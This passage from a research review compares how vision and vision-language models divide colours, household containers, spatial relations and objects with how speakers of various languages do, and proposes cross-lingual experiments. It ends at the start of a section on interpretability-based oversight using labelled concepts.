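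The models' answers followed CIEDE2000 more closely than they followed distances in RGB or the other input-based color spaces tested. When lightness was constant, CIEDE2000 accounted for all the systematic variation in sensitivity that the researchers looked for. When lightness varied too, the models departed from the formula in consistent ways.

This supports human-like discrimination much more strongly than the overlap scores count against it. Models that follow the formula have difficulty with the same kinds of differences as people, but they could still need differences twice as large. The title's claim that models inherited this pattern from the people who produced their training data is an inference, because the experiments did not vary the data.

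The choice of color scale can also make models seem to have quirks in such tests. *VLM's Eye Examination* (2024) asked older models, including LLaVA and InstructBLIP, whether two colors from the HSV hue circle were identical, and found them most sensitive to differences around red and least around green. People would probably show the same pattern on that circle, because a 30° step from pure red covers 40 or 63 units in CIELAB, depending on the direction, while the same step from pure green covers 18 or 37.

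### Sources of the disagreement

Ehab et al. and the ICLR study both used CIEDE2000 as the human standard but reached opposite conclusions, so the standard can't explain the disagreement. Apart from the problem with the overlap score, the main difference is that one team measured distances inside encoders and the other recorded the answers of complete models.

**Raw distances and trained readouts.** Cosine distance counts every part of an embedding, including parts unrelated to color, while a model answering a question can ignore those parts. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018) found a similar problem with photographs: distances in networks trained on objects predicted human similarity judgments surprisingly well but missed some of their structure, which a simple transformation of the embeddings helped recover. For color, *The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and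 AI*, a 2024 conference abstract, describes discrimination thresholds read from several networks with linear probes. As in people, the networks' sensitivity to changes in hue differed from their sensitivity to changes in chroma. A probe can therefore reveal human-like discrimination that raw distances might hide. But the probe itself can also produce some of that discrimination, so the control on plain pixel values is needed here too.

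The first stage of Qwen3-VL, which turns image patches into embeddings, fitted RGB distance almost perfectly (R² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit) and CIEDE2000 much less well (0.46), so the human-like pattern must arise later in the model. Most of the encoders Igali and Shamoi tested agreed best with COLIBRI in early layers and less toward the output, which seems to be the reverse. But their layer comparison used the correlation without controlling for color distance. An early layer that mostly passes on pixel values would score well on that correlation, especially since COLIBRI is calculated from those values. The two results are compatible if early layers keep colors arranged by their pixel values and later layers rearrange them in ways that depend on the training.

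Nadler and colleagues' results fit this less well. When their ResNet grouped striped images, the groups were hardly distinct in color at any layer, though they were more distinct in later layers than in early ones. The first layer put every image in one group. A network can respond to the stripes instead of the color, so this test may measure how well the network separates color from pattern more than how it represents color.

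Igali and Shamoi also trained linear probes to name the color of the main object and of the background in about 8,000 photographs. With encoders trained with captions, the probes were 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate on the object than on the background, while with autoencoders they did about equally well on both. A flat patch has no object, so it suits an encoder that records color everywhere. Changing from flat patches to shaded spheres raised one CLIP model's correlation with COLIBRI from 0.40 to 0.56 and left the autoencoders' correlations almost unchanged. Tests on flat patches, such as those by Ehab and colleagues, may therefore underrate models trained with captions.

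It is unclear where a vision-language model's human-like color discrimination comes from. It could arise in the later layers of the encoder, or in the language model, which receives the encoder's output and was trained on a great deal of text about color. GPT-4 compared colors much as people do when it received only written color codes, but it was also trained on images, so this result doesn't show that training on text alone would be enough. An experimenter could separate the two sources by training the same kind of probe on each layer of Qwen3-VL, using the color pairs the full model has already judged. If the probe's errors followed CIEDE2000 in layers before the language model, the encoder would be the source.

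## Asking vision-language models to name colors in different languages

A vision-language model combines an image encoder with a language model, and either part could determine where the combined model stops calling colors green and starts calling them blue. The boundary may also depend on the language of the question. A model that has learned color words from speakers of many languages could keep separate boundaries for each language, or it could use one set, probably the English one, and translate the names.

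### The naming procedure

Tests of color naming in these models follow the World Color Survey fairly closely. Alexandra Gomez-Villa and colleagues describe one in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*:

1. Fill an image of 512 by 512 pixels with a single color and add nothing else.
2. Ask "What would you call this color?" The instructions request a simple, everyday name but provide no list to choose from.
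3. Repeat the question 100 times with different random seeds. The model draws its words at random from a set of probabilities, so its answers can vary.
4. Give the color whichever name the model used most often.

An open question lets experimenters find categories that a fixed list of answers would hide. CLIP's 95% agreement with people, for example, came from choosing among eight sentences. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 vision-language models with multiple-choice questions, such as which of four colors is missing from a painting. The best model answered 83% of the color-recognition questions correctly, but that score doesn't show which color names it would use without a list of options.

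Asking one model 100 times is more like asking one person 100 times than like asking 100 people. How much the answers vary also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Gomez-Villa and colleagues left every model at its default temperature, so some models may look less certain than others just because of this setting. GLM-4.1V had 24 names that it used in all 100 answers for at least one color, while Qwen2.5 had two. It is unclear from these numbers how much of the difference comes from the models' color categories.

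### Typical colors and the whole chart

In a first experiment, the researchers showed six models the 330 chips of the Munsell chart and asked for the most basic single word that fit each one. They compared the answers with human naming data for 111 typical chips, and with two computational models of color naming for the whole chart.

| Model | 111 typical chips | Whole chart, NICE | Whole chart, Benavente model |
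|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V | 100% | 78% | 76% |
| Molmo | 98% | 82% | 83% |
| JanusPro | 98% | 81% | 81% |
| InternVL2.5 | 94% | 74% | 70% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 88% | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 | 83% | 65% | 65% |

The narrower ranges quoted earlier come from the paper's text and leave out the two weakest models. All six models scored 15 to 24 percentage points lower on the whole chart.

These averages understate the drop because the whole chart includes the typical chips. If NICE gives those 111 chips the same names as people do, Molmo agreed with it on about 73% of the other 219 chips and MiniCPM on about 52%. Some disagreement is expected, since people also disagree about the less typical chips. GLM-4.1V scored perfectly on the typical chips but did worse than Molmo and JanusPro on the whole chart, so scores on typical chips are a poor guide to which model has the most human-like boundaries.

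### Twenty-one shared terms

The main experiment used 957 colors, originally from an online survey by the webcomic XKCD, and allowed phrases such as "light blue". All the models had 21 terms in common, which made up 68% of their answers. These terms are the eleven basic English terms plus peach, magenta, lavender, teal, turquoise, olive, maroon, coral, tan and beige.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues suggest that these are perceptual categories that emerge naturally when models learn from images and text. The vocabulary could also come straight from English text. Imel and Zaslavsky used a fixed list of 14 terms, taken from the most common names in a survey of Americans, and all 14 are among the 21.

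Models that share a term may still apply it to different colors. GLM-4.1V called a wide range of blues "blue", while Qwen2.5 divided them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". About half the answers from Qwen2.5 and JanusPro used terms outside the 21 shared terms, mostly basic terms with a modifier. For these 957 colors, the researchers compared the models with one another rather than with people, so the experiment can't show which model uses "blue" more like English speakers do.

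The researchers also measured how much information hue, saturation and brightness each gave about the shared names. Hue supplied 58 to 74% of the total. Brightness supplied 31% in Qwen2.5 but only 14 to 16% in the other models, so Qwen2.5 may place some boundaries at a certain brightness where the others place them at a certain hue. Some of hue's lead may come from the researchers dividing it into 20 intervals and the other two into ten, since a finer division can carry more information.

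The language model clearly affects naming. When the researchers combined the same image encoder with language models of different sizes from the InternVL family, the shared terms made up 73% of answers with one billion parameters, 60% with eight billion and 79% with 14 billion. "Brown" fell from 10% of answers with the smallest model to 3% with the eight-billion model. Liang and colleagues also report that the language model affects accuracy on color questions more than the encoder does, but they note that encoders in current models vary little in size.

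The object in the picture also affects how models name its color. InternVL3 used modifiers such as "light" and "dark" in about 54% of its answers when the color was on a sofa and 6% when it was on a cube. Qwen2.5 used the shared terms in 55% of its answers for plain patches and 90% for objects. A comparison between languages therefore has to use exactly the same pictures.

### The same colors in ten languages

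Gomez-Villa and colleagues translated the question into nine other languages and counted the color terms that all the models used in each language. They found 22 in Chinese and 21 in English, but only 13 in Spanish, nine in German, eight in Russian, seven each in Italian and Portuguese, and six each in French, Japanese and Korean.

The researchers attribute these gaps to training data that favors English and Chinese. Russian has twelve basic color terms and Korean fifteen by the count given earlier, both more than English, so the gaps can't be due to the languages themselves. The counting method also lowers the numbers, because a term counts only if every model uses it. One model that performs poorly in French can remove most of the French terms.

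The counts seem unreliable because the lists omit the plain word for green in French, German, Italian and Portuguese, even though green ranks first or second in the researchers' frequency table for all four. Perhaps one model always added a modifier or answered in English. So the eight shared Russian terms don't mean that the models divide colors into eight categories when they answer in Russian.

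Russian would be the most useful of these languages for testing which language's color boundaries the models follow, because it has two words for blue, "goluboy" (light) and "siniy" (dark). The frequency table has only one entry for blue in Russian, so it doesn't show whether the models distinguish the two.

### GPT-4 in English and Russian

An earlier experiment did compare a model's Russian color names with those of Russian speakers, though without images. For *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Raja Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4, then a leading model, the 330 Munsell chips as hex codes, which are text codes for the amounts of red, green and blue in a color. GPT-4 listed 15 basic colors in English and in Russian, then chose a name from each list ten times for every chip. The researchers also had 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers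 choose from the same lists.

GPT-4 scored 0.54 on the adjusted Rand index against the Russian speakers, slightly below its 0.59 in English. The researchers had no second group of Russian speakers to show how closely humans agree with each other, so it is unclear how much GPT-4 could improve on 0.54.

The next table shows how many chips had each name as their most common answer.

| Russian name | Approximate English meaning | GPT-4 | Russian speakers |
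|---|---|---|---|
| Goluboy | Light blue | 33 | 26 |
| Siniy | Blue | 18 | 29 |
| Lilovyy | Lilac | 20 | 18 |
| Fioletovyy | Violet | 27 | 32 |

GPT-4 gives 51 chips one of the two blue names and people give 55, but GPT-4 calls 65% of these chips "goluboy" and people only 47%. GPT-4 therefore seems to put the boundary at a darker blue than Russian speakers do, though the counts alone don't show which chips they name differently. Simple translation from English would probably have the opposite effect, because a model that turned every "blue" into "siniy" would use "siniy" for more chips than people do, and GPT-4 uses it for fewer.

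Hex codes often appear next to color names in web pages and design guides, so GPT-4 could have learned many of these names without relating them to anything visual. Imel and Zaslavsky found signs that models depend on the notation. Their four best models' color names matched English much less well when the same colors were given as CIELAB coordinates instead of RGB values. They also found that, among models that accept both codes and images, smaller ones named colors better from images, while larger ones did no better and sometimes did worse. GPT-4's Russian names for codes may therefore differ from the names a model would give to the same colors in images.

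### Color descriptions inside text models

The color names a model gives show only its final output. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) examined the earlier layers of five text models and one vision-language model, PaliGemma2. All six received written descriptions such as "dark green" rather than images. The main set of descriptions came from people who had named known colors in ten languages. At each layer, the researchers averaged a model's internal numbers over the words of a description to get one representation per description.

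They then compared tables of similarities with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). They turned each distance d into a similarity, exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the median distance, and adjusted each table so that its rows and columns averaged zero. For two adjusted tables K and L, the measure is

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √[Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²].

The score is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and near 0 if they are unrelated. L can come from CIELAB, to test whether the model arranges colors as people see them. It can also come from the same model's representations of descriptions in another language.

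The match with CIELAB was weak. In samples of 122 English descriptions, it peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 in the first few layers of the text models and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. Agreement between languages was higher, at 0.56 to 0.71 where the text enters the model and 0.29 to 0.56 in the last layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a color structure that is partly shared across languages but comes from patterns in text rather than from perception.

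Some of the high agreement at the start may come from words that languages spell alike, such as "magenta", because the model has not yet combined any words at that point. The lower agreement in later layers is better evidence of a shared structure. PaliGemma2's agreement fell from 0.56 to 0.34, within or close to the range of the text models, so its training on images did not obviously bring the languages closer together.

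The weak match with CIELAB may also understate what the models represent about color. The representation of "shark skin", one of the English descriptions, presumably contains a good deal about sharks. The match peaked at 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions with a basic color term and at 0.07 to 0.10 for the others. Linear probes trained on the representations distinguished warm from cool colors with up to 96.7% accuracy, so they do contain this information even though it has little effect on the overall distances. However, the task is fairly easy when a description contains a word like "green".

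Loyola and colleagues also argue that layers closer to CIELAB do better on color tasks. Their evidence is thin, since only 12.5% of the 120 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The decline in agreement between languages is more relevant to a test with images, and it suggests looking for effects of the question's language in the later layers of the language model.

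### One series of blues, two languages

A direct test would show a vision-language model the same shades of blue and change only the language. *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for another task. Each picture contained two colored shapes, a text assigned an item to each color, and the model had to answer a question about which item belonged to one of the shapes. It was right 99.5% of the time when the text and question were in English, but 90% of the time when the text was in Mandarin and the question in Arabic.

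The model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one fell by about half between these two conditions, from 5.45 to 2.80 in log-probability. A test of color names should therefore record the probability of each name as well as the final answer. It should also check prompt length. Arabic took up more of the model's input than English, and 12% of the all-Arabic prompts were cut off at the input limit, so part of the effect may be unrelated to how the model links words to pictures.

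The series of 20 blues from the Russian-blue experiment on people is a good starting point, but models have to name the colors without being given options. When the experiment required English speakers to divide the series into light and dark blue, they put the boundary in nearly the same place as Russian speakers did, so a model choosing between two names could match both groups equally well. The groups are more likely to differ in whether they make the distinction without prompting.

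The test could proceed as follows.

1. Render the 20 blues as plain patches and on one simple object. Add a series of greens from light to dark with steps of the same size in CIEDE2000, since both languages have a single basic word for green.
2. Ask for each color's name 100 times in English and 100 times in Russian. Also ask in Russian for an English answer, and in English for a Russian one, to separate the effects of the question's language from those of the answer's.
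3. Have native speakers of each language name the same colors several times on calibrated screens.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve to the answers of each speaker who uses two names for the blues, and to the model's answers in the same language. Check how often the model makes the distinction compared with speakers, and whether its boundary falls within their range.
5. Compare the model's internal representations of the blues under the two languages.

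The fifth step depends on the order of the prompt. The image encoder usually processes the picture without the question, so its output can't change with the language. In many language models, each position can also use only what came before it. If the picture comes first, its representation can't depend on whether the words after it are Russian or English. The experimenter should therefore put the instructions before the picture.

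For pairs of blues that are equally far apart in CIEDE2000, the experimenter can then calculate

R = average distance between blues on opposite sides of the boundary / average distance between blues on the same side.

In an invented example, these distances are 0.12 and 0.10 with English instructions and 0.18 and 0.10 with Russian ones. R rises from 1.2 to 1.8, so the model separates the blues more at the boundary when the instructions are in Russian. Repeating the calculation for the greens tests whether Russian instructions exaggerate the difference between light and dark colors in general.

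A larger R would matter only if the model used the extra separation. Chakraborty and colleagues addressed this kind of question by swapping the internal states of two objects at one layer and measuring how much the probability of the right answer fell. An experimenter could copy the states that represent the picture from a Russian run into an English one and see whether the English answers change. The experimenter could also show the model three blues and ask which of two matches the third, a task that requires no color names.

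### Interpreting the results

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The names change with the language, but R and the matching answers do not | The language affects only the choice of word, and the model has one representation of the blues |
| R is high for the blues in both languages, but not for the greens | The distinction is a lasting feature of the model, perhaps learned from Russian captions |
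| R and accuracy at matching across the boundary both rise in Russian | The language changes how the model processes the picture |
| The model answers "siniy" wherever its English answer is "blue" | The model translates English categories |
| The boundary lies outside the range of Russian speakers | The model has Russian words but not Russian boundaries |

The last two results can occur with any of the first three, because they concern the names, not the representation. GPT-4 called few chips "siniy", which resembles the last result. If R is high in both languages, the experimenter should repeat the measurement on an encoder trained without Russian text. If R is also high for that encoder, this would suggest that the effect comes from the colors themselves or the pictures.

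If R and matching accuracy both rise in Russian, the model would resemble the Russian speakers whose advantage disappeared while they rehearsed digits, because both effects would depend on language being used at the time. But a model may also process pictures differently in Russian because its Russian is weaker than its English. Also testing German, which has one basic word for blue, and Greek, for which Chakraborty and colleagues cite an effect like the Russian one, would help separate these explanations. If the effect comes from having two basic words for blue, it should appear in Russian and Greek but not in German.

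### Newer models and languages with few color terms

The naming studies mostly tested models that are now well behind the best available. The most advanced model Imel and Zaslavsky tested was Gemini 2.0, and the main experiment of Gomez-Villa and colleagues used models with only seven to nine billion parameters. Larger models trained to follow instructions tended to match English better, so current models may well do better in English, but that doesn't mean they follow Russian speakers more closely when they answer in Russian.

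The way a model names colors can also change during training. Imel and Zaslavsky tested saved versions of Olmo 2 32B and found that its color naming moved only slightly closer to English during the first stage, which covered up to six trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The match with English then jumped within 1,000 steps of the second stage, which included examples of following instructions. A result for one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

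Languages with few color terms are a harder test of whether a model can use color boundaries other than English ones. Mylonas and colleagues have collected color names from Himba speakers, which could be compared with a model's answers. However, models have probably been trained on very little Himba text, so a failure to answer a question in Himba could be due to poor knowledge of the language rather than the model's color categories.

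The experimenter could avoid this by teaching the categories within the prompt. Imel and Zaslavsky gave models six examples for each invented word, then had them name the whole Munsell chart. The same method would work with chips that Himba speakers have named, if the experimenter replaced the Himba words with invented ones. If the model tends toward human-like categories, it should extend the words to the remaining chips much as Himba speakers do.

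A simple control gives each chip the name of the nearest example in RGB. In Imel and Zaslavsky's hardest condition, with 14 invented words, Gemini 2.0 ended up closer to the languages of the World Color Survey than this control did, while the leading open-weight models ended up further away. A second control is to rotate the Himba categories around the hue circle and teach the model the rotated version. If the model learns both versions equally well, its success with the real categories shows that it can learn from examples, but not that it favors the boundaries people use.

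## Extending the comparison to objects, containers and spatial relations

The color tests depend on a chart whose chips differ along three measured dimensions. An experimenter can step evenly from green to blue, and can rotate a set of categories around the hue circle to see how well they would fit by chance. Jars and bottles have no comparable series or circle, and most perceptual categories are more like them than like colors.

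### What can replace the chart

Researchers replace the color chart with a fixed set of pictures, names for those pictures in several languages, and human judgments of how similar the pictured things are. The similarity judgments take the place of CIELAB distance, but they cover only the pictures people have compared, whereas CIELAB gives a distance for any two colors.

In *Everybody Likes to Sleep*, Kučerová and List (2025) linked 17 object-naming datasets, covering 30 languages from ten families, to a shared list of concepts. Such datasets typically have one clear picture per concept, so they resemble a color test limited to chips that everyone names alike. For example, a picture of an ordinary cup can't show where speakers switch from "cup" to "bowl".

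Finding the boundary between two object names requires testing objects that fall between them. In 1973 the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of cups that grew steadily wider relative to their depth, and they gradually switched from "cup" to "bowl". When they imagined the vessel full of mashed potatoes, they switched at a narrower width. The boundary therefore depends on what people think the object is for as well as on its shape.

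Free descriptions are another source of names. In *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, Berger and Ponti (2024) compared what people mentioned when describing photographs in 31 languages. Speakers of all the languages tended to mention people and animals, but how often they mentioned landscape varied widely. Japanese descriptions included clothing far more often than English ones. These data give less information about category boundaries, because a speaker who leaves out a jacket may still have a word for it.

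An experimenter can replace rotation with random category systems, generated as Carlsson and colleagues did for color but using human similarity judgments instead of color distances. If many of these systems match a language as well as the model does, the model may match the language only because the model groups similar things together.

### Household containers

In 1999, Barbara Malt and colleagues compared how speakers of American English, Argentine Spanish and Mandarin named photographs of 60 household containers and sorted them by similarity. The containers were mostly bottles, jars and similar objects. The table shows for how many containers each name was the most common.

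| Language | Most widely used names | Number of names |
|---|---|---|
| American English | Jar (19), bottle (16), container (15) | 7 |
| Argentine Spanish | Frasco (28), envase (6), bidón (6) | 15 |
| Mandarin | Ping (40), guan (10), tong (5) | 5 |

Despite these differences, the three groups largely agreed about which containers were similar, so names don't follow directly from similarity. In Argentine Spanish, for example, a baby bottle is called a "mamadera", not a "botella", however much it looks like other bottles. Languages also divide furniture differently. English separates a chair for one person from a sofa for several, while Mandarin separates hard seats from upholstered ones.

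Mandarin speakers gave both containers the same name in 841 of the 1,770 possible pairs, while English speakers did so in 409. This difference limits how closely the two languages can match. Even if every English category fitted entirely inside a Mandarin one, the adjusted Rand index between them could not exceed 0.50. A model that named the containers exactly as Mandarin speakers do would therefore get at most a moderate score against English.

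A network trained only on images could match the similarity judgments that the three groups share. It could not match all three naming systems with one set of categories, so a good similarity score would not show which naming system its categories match. Measuring efficiency would not show this either, because container names, like color terms, are close to the theoretical optimum, as Xie and Alanwar note.

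A vision-language model could in principle follow each language's naming pattern when asked in that language. The obvious test is to show it the 60 photographs and ask it to name the objects in English, Spanish and Mandarin, without a list of options. No such test of container naming appears to have been published. The closest study in terms of language range, *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026), compares the numerical representations of words for 196 concepts in 81 languages. It uses no pictures or new human responses, so it can't show which objects a model would call "bottle".

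Data on bilinguals and on variation among speakers of the same language would help interpret the result. In 2005, Eef Ameel and colleagues found that Belgians who spoke both Dutch and French named household objects more alike in their two languages than monolingual speakers of those languages did. A multilingual model whose English and Spanish categories partly converge might therefore resemble a bilingual person. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that others shared their own. As with color, a model can realistically agree with people only as much as they agree with each other.

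### "In", "on" and tight fit

English uses "in" when one thing contains another and "on" when one supports another. The Korean verb "kkita" means fitting things together tightly, and it applies to some cases of containment and some of support.

| Action | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Putting an apple in a bowl | in | nehta |
| Putting a cassette in its case | in | kkita |
| Putting a ring on a finger | on | kkita |
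| Putting a cup on a table | on | nohta |

Neither language simply has finer categories than the other. English groups the cassette with the apple, and Korean groups it with the ring.

In 2003, Laraine McDonough, Soonja Choi and Jean Mandler tested whether people make these distinctions without being asked to name anything. They showed scenes to adults and to infants aged 9 to 14 months, and measured where they looked. The infants distinguished tight containment from both loose support and loose containment. Korean-speaking adults also distinguished tight from loose containment, but English-speaking adults did not. In 2004, Susan Hespos and Elizabeth Spelke found that five-month-old infants in English-speaking homes distinguished tight from loose fit.

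English-speaking adults can see that a cassette fits its case tightly, and can say so, but the adults in these experiments didn't spontaneously group the events by fit. One explanation is that people pay less attention to a distinction that their language does not regularly mark. Infants in English-speaking homes do make this distinction, although "in" does not mark it. In the evidence on color, by contrast, infants' categories resembled ones common across languages, including English. A network trained without words might also distinguish tight from loose fit, and an experimenter who compared it only with English would count a category shared with infants and Korean speakers as an error.

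To look for a category boundary in a model, the experimenter needs a measure of fit. *Discovering containment* (2016) describes a computer model that recognizes containment from an apparent contradiction, in which one object is in front of another at one point and behind it at another. The model measures tightness as the length of the boundary it detects divided by the full length of the internal boundary. A simpler measure for a new experiment would be the gap between a peg and its hole in millimeters. The experiment should probably use videos, since a photograph may not show whether a peg would wobble.

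Tests of spatial language in vision-language models have mostly covered other relations. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) tests mainly left, right, front and back, which are ambiguous. For an English speaker, a ball "in front of" a tree is usually on the speaker's side of it, while for a Hausa speaker it can be on the far side. The tested models tended to follow English conventions even when answering in other languages. The paper also notes that Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, locates things only by fixed directions and has no equivalent of "left" relative to a viewer. The scoring assumed that each word covers a regular region of space, though these regions vary between individuals and cultures.

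*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines how five open-weight models process the relations left, right, above and below, and one experiment also includes on, under, front and behind. It does not cover tight fit, and no published test appears to have compared how models use "in", "on" and the Korean verb "kkita" (to fit tightly).

A first version of the experiment would need only three videos: a peg going tightly into a hole, a peg going loosely into a wider hole, and a ring going tightly onto a post. If asked which video is the odd one out, a model that groups by containment would choose the ring, while one that groups by fit would choose the loose peg. The experimenter could repeat the question in English and Korean, using many different objects to check that the model was not choosing by shape.

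Comparisons of spatial terms also need their own controls. According to *Symmetry in category systems across languages*, 90 systems of compass directions from Australia tend strongly toward four terms, probably because category systems in languages tend to be symmetrical. A model with four such directions would match many of these languages in number of terms, even if it had learned nothing specific to any of them.

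### Dimensions of objects

For objects in general, no one knows in advance which properties matter. Researchers can infer them from odd-one-out judgments, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. The third object affects how similar the other two seem. For example, an orange and a ball seem more alike next to a dog than next to a cake.

The method gives each object a score of zero or more on a set of unnamed dimensions. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores,

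s(i, j) = Σ(d) x(i, d) x(j, d),

and in the usual model the probability that a person keeps i and j together, making k the odd one out, is

p(k is odd) = exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, j) + exp s(i, k) + exp s(j, k)].

A program adjusts the scores until they predict as many choices as possible, while keeping most scores at zero. People then label each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

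In an invented example with two dimensions, "food" and "round", a cake scores 2 and 0, a ball 0 and 2, and an orange 1.5 and 1. The orange has a similarity of 3 to the cake and 2 to the ball, so the ball is the odd one out 71% of the time. If another system gives the orange a 2 for roundness, the orange's similarity to the ball rises to 4, and the cake is the odd one out 72% of the time. Both systems have the same dimensions, which would get the same labels, and they differ only in how much weight the orange's shape has.

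*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to people and to VGG-16, a network trained on the object labels of ImageNet. The human data were 4.7 million choices among pictures of 1,854 objects. For the network, the researchers calculated 20 million choices from its embeddings of 13 pictures of each object, always pairing the two most similar pictures. They obtained 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

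Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar. Some were semantic, such as food, technology and things found at home, while others were visual, such as round, green and stringy. But two raters judged that people's dimensions were mostly semantic, whereas far more of the network's were visual or a mixture of the two. Four other networks had the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions. In VGG-16, the bias was stronger in earlier layers.

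The researchers then tested whether the labels for the network's dimensions were right. They located the parts of a picture that raised a dimension's score, generated new pictures that raised it as far as possible, and changed the color, shape or background of existing ones. The results largely supported the labels, but a direct comparison showed that the network's dimensions still differed from people's. Even the best-matched pairs correlated at only about 0.80, and the match was imperfect for "animal". Overall, the network's object similarities correlated with people's at 0.55.

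The 2025 comparison mostly concerns one older network. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for dimensions that recur across 162 models. They described each model's object similarities with 50 dimensions and scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. People then labeled 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. They labeled 80% of the most shared dimensions as semantic or a mixture of semantic and visual.

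This is compatible with the visual bias found in 2025, because a network can have many visual dimensions while the ones it shares with other networks are mostly semantic. The shared dimensions also predict human choices better. Using the more widely shared half of each model's dimensions, the researchers predicted 42% of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Both scores are well below the best achievable accuracy, which earlier work by Martin Hebart and colleagues put at about 67% because people disagree with one another. The shared half gets about a quarter of the way from guessing to that limit, and the other half about a tenth.

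The less widely shared dimensions nevertheless matter about as much to each model's own similarities as the widely shared ones. On the whole, removing a widely shared dimension reduced the accuracy of the model's reconstructed similarity table no more than removing one that few other models had. A description of a model that covers only its interpretable dimensions can therefore omit much of what determines which objects the model treats as alike.

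In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that networks matched humans well on food and animals but poorly on objects related to royalty or sports. A crown and a throne belong together because of what people do with them, which their appearance reveals only indirectly. Larger networks did no better, but the training data and task made a clear difference. Further training can also help. Mahner and colleagues examined nine models that Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) had trained toward human similarity judgments in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. Eight of the nine had more widely shared dimensions than before.

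### "Dog", "animal" or "poodle"

Objects belong to categories at several levels, so a model can label a picture correctly without using the word a person would. People usually call a dog a "dog", rather than an "animal" or a "poodle". The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues called this middle level the basic level in 1976. Experts tend to use more specific names in their own field.

In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested two open models, Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters) and Molmo (7 billion). They took 50 pictures from each of 565 basic-level categories and asked each model, in English, to describe the main subject "in minimal words". Llama's answers contained the basic-level word for 60% of pictures, and Molmo's for 52%. When the models were prompted to act as experts, the figures fell to 54% and 49%.

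Sawyer and colleagues conclude that the models prefer basic-level names as people do, because both models scored above 50%. That threshold is based on the idea that people use the basic level most often, not on data about how people name these pictures. The scoring also counted any answer without the expected word as a failure to use the basic level, so a model that mistook an antelope for a deer would have lost the point despite using a basic-level name. The models could therefore use basic-level names more often than the scores suggest, but without human answers scored the same way, no one can tell whether they use them as often as people do.

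The smaller effects are less certain. As expected from earlier research on people, both models used basic-level names less often for non-biological things than for biological ones. The published counts give 59% against 63% for Llama and 51% against 54% for Molmo. The statistical tests treated all 28,250 pictures as independent, although a model that fails to give the expected word for one picture of an anchor will probably fail on the other 49. If success rates varied between categories with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the difference between the 204 biological and 361 other categories would have a standard error of about three points, and neither gap would be convincing. The drop under the expert prompt may have another cause, because the models had to use part of a 30-token limit to introduce themselves as experts.

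Both models are also well behind current ones. A better test would collect the names people use for the same pictures in several languages and score wrong identifications separately from names that are too general or too specific.

### Where color is likely to mislead

Some findings about color seem to carry over to objects. In 2026, Mahner and colleagues measured how widely the networks that Akbarinia had tested on color shared object dimensions with other models. The training tasks ranked in the same order as they had for color, with those involving meaning first and two-dimensional ones last. However, all these networks scored low, and sharing dimensions with other models is only indirect evidence of resembling people. The readout method also matters for objects, as it does for color. Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2022 that a linear transformation learned from one set of human similarity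 judgments substantially improved a network's match with two other sets. Similarly, linear probes can reveal color discrimination that raw distances don't show.

Results from color probably overstate how closely models match people on categories that depend on use or custom. Akbarinia's simple RGB rule, which uses no network, matched people on about two thirds of the color chips. No comparable pixel rule can identify which containers Argentine speakers call "frasco" or group a throne with a crown.

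Mismatches outside color may also be harder to locate. When two languages both have words for green and blue, most disagreements lie near the boundary, so an experimenter knows where to look. With containers, an object that looks like a typical bottle can have a different name because of a special use. Korean and English group spatial relations by different properties, so testing more examples near the edge of "in" would not reveal the Korean tight-fit category.

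For common animals and foods, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Many networks learn to recognize these things, but none of their training pictures resemble a plain patch of color, so a poor score on color chips could make such a network look less human than it would on dogs and oranges. Chips may not represent even color well. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* treats uniform chips as only a useful baseline because models name colors differently on objects.

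An experimenter could measure these biases by running the same models on 60 color chips and Malt's 60 containers, and having people sort and name both sets. The experimenter could then score each model against how much people agree with one another on each set, and test whether the models' color scores predict their container scores.

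## What a mismatch does to oversight that relies on named concepts

A model can still give useful answers if it divides colors or containers differently from people. The difference matters more in named-concept oversight, where an inspector reads labeled variables inside a model and assumes the labels have their ordinary meanings. Engineers get these variables from concept bottleneck models, concept directions, probes, and sparse autoencoders.

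### Three sources of labeled variables

**Concept bottleneck models** make each decision in two stages. One part of the network turns an image into scores for concepts that people chose beforehand, such as "curved beak", and another part predicts the answer from those scores:

image → concept scores → answer.

An inspector can see the scores behind a decision and correct any that look wrong, and the model then recalculates the answer. This assumes that the "curved beak" score matches what a person would call a curved beak, even when the beak is only slightly curved.

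**Concept directions** come from networks that engineers have already trained. An engineer collects examples with and without a concept and trains a linear probe to separate their embeddings. The probe calculates

s(x) = w · x + b,

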